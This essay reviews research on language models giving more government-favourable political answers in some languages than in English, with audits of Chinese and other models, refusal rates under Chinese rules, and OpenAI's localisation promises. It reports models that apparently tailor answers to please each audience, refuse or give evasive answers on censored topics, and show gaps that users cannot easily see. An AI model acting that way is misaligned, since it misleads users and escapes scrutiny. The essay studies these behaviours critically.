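In the fourth and fifth studies, the team put questions to commercial models in both languages. Nine people rated pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, and language models also acted as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable 75.3% of the time. The result held for questions that real users had asked chatbots, and it extended to questions about Russia and North Korea. The percentage does not measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were, so a model that added one polite adjective to each of them could score 100%.

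### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study covers countries with a dominant language whose speakers mostly live there. This makes it easier to connect text in that language with one government, but it leaves out widely shared languages such as Arabic and Spanish. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language. The local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government in countries without a free press. In countries with a free press, the two sets of answers differed little, and the local-language answers were sometimes slightly less favourable.

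This fits the Chinese results well, but the researchers could not test it by changing a country's press laws. Countries with little press freedom also differ in other ways, such as how much digital text exists in their languages. Turkmen has far less than German, and a model that writes Turkmen badly may fall back on bland, polite phrases that a judge would call favourable. This is a less likely explanation for the Chinese results, because Chinese has a huge amount of text.

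A government can also influence a model by removing text. If censors delete reports of protests for years, a model trained on what remains will have less information about protests. This is the same problem as selective translation, except that nobody has to choose what the model's users see.

### The same audits on current models

Waight and colleagues audited commercial models in 2023 and 2024, and the companies have since retired most of them. When the paper appeared, the researchers also published *Model Audit*, a replication with current models. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked each model 828 questions about the leaders, institutions and reputations of six countries, once in English and once in Chinese. They translated the answers so that both were in the same language,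 and a panel of six models judged which was more favourable.

All nine models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own phrase. *Cross-Model Audit* compared the models with one another in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model, so it would do so in roughly 98 of 100 comparisons with that model. A test that measured only consistency between languages would make DeepSeek V4 Pro look better than most of the others.

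In the original study, judges scored refusals like any other answer, and the refusals usually lost. The replication instead drops every question that a model refused in either language, which removes 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini. The dropped questions may well be the most sensitive ones. Four of the six judges are also among the nine models they assessed, although using a panel should reduce the effect of any preference a judge has for its own style.

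*Cross-National Audit* also finds the same relationship with press freedom in the newer models, using about 135 questions per country.

Newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases. Part of that increase may come from how the team tested them. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write answers up to four times as long, which gave the scoring program more places to find a match. These differences wouldn't explain why models complete state phrases as often as general ones, since both kinds went through the same test.

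### Chinese rules and Chinese models

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require models to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer certain services to the public, and must screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had registered with the internet regulator by November 2025.

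Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that had been censored on social media. Each model got every question in about 100 separate conversations.

When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often than the GPT and Llama models. BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the GPT and Llama models refused between 0% and 2.8%. CEIAS gives the range for the Chinese models as 30–60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.

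The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the non-Chinese models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.

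Pan and Xu then asked whether training text could explain this. If it were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, and Chinese and non-Chinese models should behave similarly in Chinese. Every model they tested in both languages did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The Chinese models were much closer to the others on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

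The answers to less sensitive questions don't entirely rule out the influence of training text. Censors remove material about dissidents, so a model trained mainly on the Chinese internet would have had the least text to learn from on the most sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so some answers counted as refusals may reflect a lack of information. Pan and Xu accept that training text may have contributed.

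ChatGLM supports the explanation that regulation caused the refusals, because the version Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect and refused least among the Chinese models. But it also came from an academic group, which could explain its lower refusal rate, and one early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that the rules caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date.

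Together, the two research projects suggest that text and rules have different effects. American models that no Chinese regulator has approved still give more favourable answers in Chinese, so answers can differ between languages without such rules. Rules may matter more for the difference between a Chinese and an American model in the same language. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing models from both countries in two languages, as *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) did with American and Chinese political issues.

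### Later training in English

Further training in English could either preserve a difference between languages or widen it. Suppose that after the first phase of training, a model's answers about a government score 60 out of 100 for favourability in English and 75 in the local language. If later training in English lowers both scores by 10 points, the gap stays at 15. If it lowers the English score by 10 but the local-language score by only 4, the gap grows to 21.

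The best evidence comes from Weeber and colleagues, who found that political training in English moved a model's answers by similar amounts in five Western European languages. Such training would leave any existing gap between the answers in those languages roughly unchanged. The effect may transfer less well to other languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a finding by Shen and others that safety training works less well in languages with less training data.

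We can't identify the cause by comparing versions of a model either. GPT-3.5's answers moved far to the economic right in French, but those of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did not. OpenAI may have changed the later training, but the training text and the models also changed.

### Search results and guesses about the user

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A question in Turkish is likely to bring up Turkish pages, so the answer may reflect recent Turkish news coverage, regardless of what the model learned in training. Search can't explain every difference, because GPT-3.5 gave different casualty figures in Arabic and Hebrew without access to the web.

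None of these studies isolates the effect of search. An auditor could measure it by asking the same questions with search switched on and off. If the Chinese answer were more favourable in 70% of comparisons without search and 80% with it, search would be adding 10 percentage points. Pan and Xu point out that tests like theirs, which query a model directly, may not capture what people see in a consumer app. The Ernie Bot app, for example, erased the whole conversation in response to some questions.

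A model may also infer the user's opinions from the language. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers they agree with. If a model has learned that Greek speakers usually consider the Aegean islands Greek, it may give that answer to users who write in Greek because agreeing with users earned higher ratings in training. GPT-4o-mini's answers on the islands favoured Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish, which fits this explanation. The same pattern would appear if the model were repeating what most Greek and Turkish texts say.

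Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that in Helwe and colleagues' test of 15 models, changing the prompt language spread a model's political scores about two and a half times as widely as assigning it different nationalities. This suggests that language does more than signal a nationality, because otherwise naming the nationality should have had at least as much effect. But playing a Turkish citizen is different from trying to please a Turkish user, and machine translation may have increased the effect of language.

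A better test would keep the language the same and change what the user reveals. An auditor could ask about the Communist Party in Chinese and mention in half of the prompts that the user is a critic of the party. If the favourable answers came from a guess about the user, most of the difference from the English answers should disappear in that half.

### How a model differs from a politician

A politician who tells two audiences different things usually does so deliberately. Netanyahu spoke in English about further withdrawals, then a few hours later posted a Hebrew video that left them out. A language model has no policy of its own to hide. The researchers write in the Good Authority article that they found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models in the past. They also don't claim that AI companies were trying to please governments, according to Blueprint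 for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*.

The differences between a model's answers may still originate in someone's intent. Chinese officials script newspaper articles to persuade readers at home and, under the principle of *neiwai youbie*, prepare different material for foreigners. A model that learns from both could pass on the party's double message without anyone at the AI company planning it. Governments may also start writing for chatbots on purpose now that they know it could work. Hendrix (2026) raises the same risk in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*.

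A politician normally remembers what he told the other audience, but a model starting a new conversation has no record of the answer it gave someone else in another language, though it could produce a similar one if asked. Its developer can easily compare the two answers and, now that these audits have been published, has good reason to. A developer that knows the answers differ and leaves them that way is closer to the politician's position than the model is.

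The two cases also differ in who benefits. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the speaker gains directly when each audience believes what he wants it to believe. The language model gains nothing, but its developer might, because users may return to a chatbot that agrees with them and governments may be less likely to ban it. These incentives don't explain ChatGPT's favourable answers about China well, because the Chinese government began blocking access to ChatGPT in February 2023. OpenAI has Chinese-speaking customers elsewhere, but there is no obvious reason to think they all admire the Communist Party.

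Differences between languages are also usually easier to catch in a leader's speeches than in a chatbot's answers. A leader's speech to voters is usually public, so a monitor can record it and publish a translation. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, and usually nobody but an auditor compares it with the answer in another language.

### Tailoring or inherited text

People who call this tailoring have a serious argument, because the same product gives two groups different answers to the same question, and each answer tends to be close to what that group's newspapers or government would like it to hear. The pattern appears in every model in the replication. A Chinese speaker who asks whether the country is a democracy and gets a misleading answer is misled even if the answer was an accident. Tailoring can also arise without anyone planning it, since training can teach a model to please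 each audience if raters reward agreeable answers.

The argument for inherited text has stronger experimental support. Waight and colleagues changed Llama's answers by adding news articles, without giving the model any information about its users or rewarding it for pleasing them. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. Shared pieces of written text explain that result much better than audience-pleasing does, because more favourable answers about the Chinese government would be unlikely to please Japanese speakers.

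The comparison across countries supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. A model that flattered every nation would presumably praise democratic governments more in their own languages, and this doesn't happen. But the model might have learned that people in democracies like to complain about their governments, in which case criticism would be the flattering answer.

A reader who looked up the same air strike in an Arabic and a Hebrew newspaper would also find different accounts, and would not accuse the library of tailoring its answers. The comparison is imperfect because the library keeps both newspapers under their own names, while a chatbot merges its sources into a single confident answer. Two of the paper's seven authors also have financial interests in AI-related companies, and one of the two accepted a job at Google DeepMind after the paper's acceptance. These ties are relevant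 because the paper's explanation puts much of the responsibility on governments rather than developers, but the Llama experiment doesn't require readers to trust the authors.

When models answer favourably about China in Chinese, their training text is a better-supported explanation than an effort to please the user. Nobody has done an experiment that would separate these explanations for disputes such as the one over the Aegean islands. Even if training text explains how a difference arose, it is a poor excuse for a developer who finds the difference and doesn't correct it.

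### A difference that users cannot see

Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that language divides a chatbot's users into groups that can't observe one another. Dissatisfied customers can normally leave or complain, but Spanish speakers can't respond to a difference they don't know exists, so the developer feels no pressure to remove it. On this view, people would have to compare answers across languages to hold the developer accountable.

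They also suggest that developers have more reason to check political answers in English, because journalists, regulators and researchers mostly test models in English. Suppose checking one language costs a company $1 million and a scandal would cost it $5 million. If the chance of exposure is 50% in English, skipping the check costs an average of $2.5 million, so the check is worth paying for. If the chance is 5% in a smaller language, skipping the check costs an average of $250,000, and a company that cared only about money would skip it.

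This assumption about incentives is plausible but untested, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge. They had no information on developers' goals or on what developers spend on each language. Their results can't settle the question either. Outside the OpenAI family, Mistral Large had the largest shift in French, and Mistral is based in the European Union, whose AI law might encourage it to pay more attention to French. But differences in training text or users could produce the same result. Qwen-2.5 had no robust shifts in three languages that are all marginal markets for Alibaba, which doesn't obviously fit the idea that neglect creates gaps.

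Company records of how many raters and testers work in each language would be the most direct evidence. Without those records, researchers could check whether a gap closes after an audit gets publicity in the language concerned. The 2026 replication doesn't test this, because its models were already available when the paper came out.

The first part of the argument doesn't depend on developers' motives, because a difference that arose by accident is just as hard for users to see. "Cannot" is a little strong, though, since bilingual people can compare answers themselves, and anyone can have a chatbot translate a question and then ask it in the other language. Few people have a reason to do that before they suspect a difference. A published comparison, like a translated speech, lets each audience see what the other was told.

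### What OpenAI's rules promise

OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* states that adapting a model to a country or language may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This is close to the distinction between divergence and a change of tone in a leader's speeches. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, says that localisation should never override any principle ranked above a guideline, except to comply with the law.

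When a law requires it to omit information, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to identify anything it adds. These promises could matter for OpenAI for Countries, the programme in which it is exploring national versions of its products, because governments may ask for changes beyond translation.

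The rules are clearer about deliberate changes than about inherited ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. System messages are instructions that a company gives a model before the user's question. A slant that comes from newspapers in the training text involves no such instruction or intention, so it could persist without breaking that commitment, though it would still go against the broader rule about objectivity.

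GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese, but the favourability ratings don't show whether they broke the rule on substance. A judge would rate a Chinese answer as more favourable if it used warmer adjectives, which the rule allows, or if it didn't mention that China lacks competitive national elections, which the rule forbids. An auditor would have to list the facts in the answers in each language and compare them.

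The promise about legal omissions is easier to check. An auditor in Australia could ask ChatGPT in Thai and in English for the same criticism of Thailand's king. If only the Thai answer left something out, the legal exception wouldn't cover the omission, because the auditor is outside Thailand.
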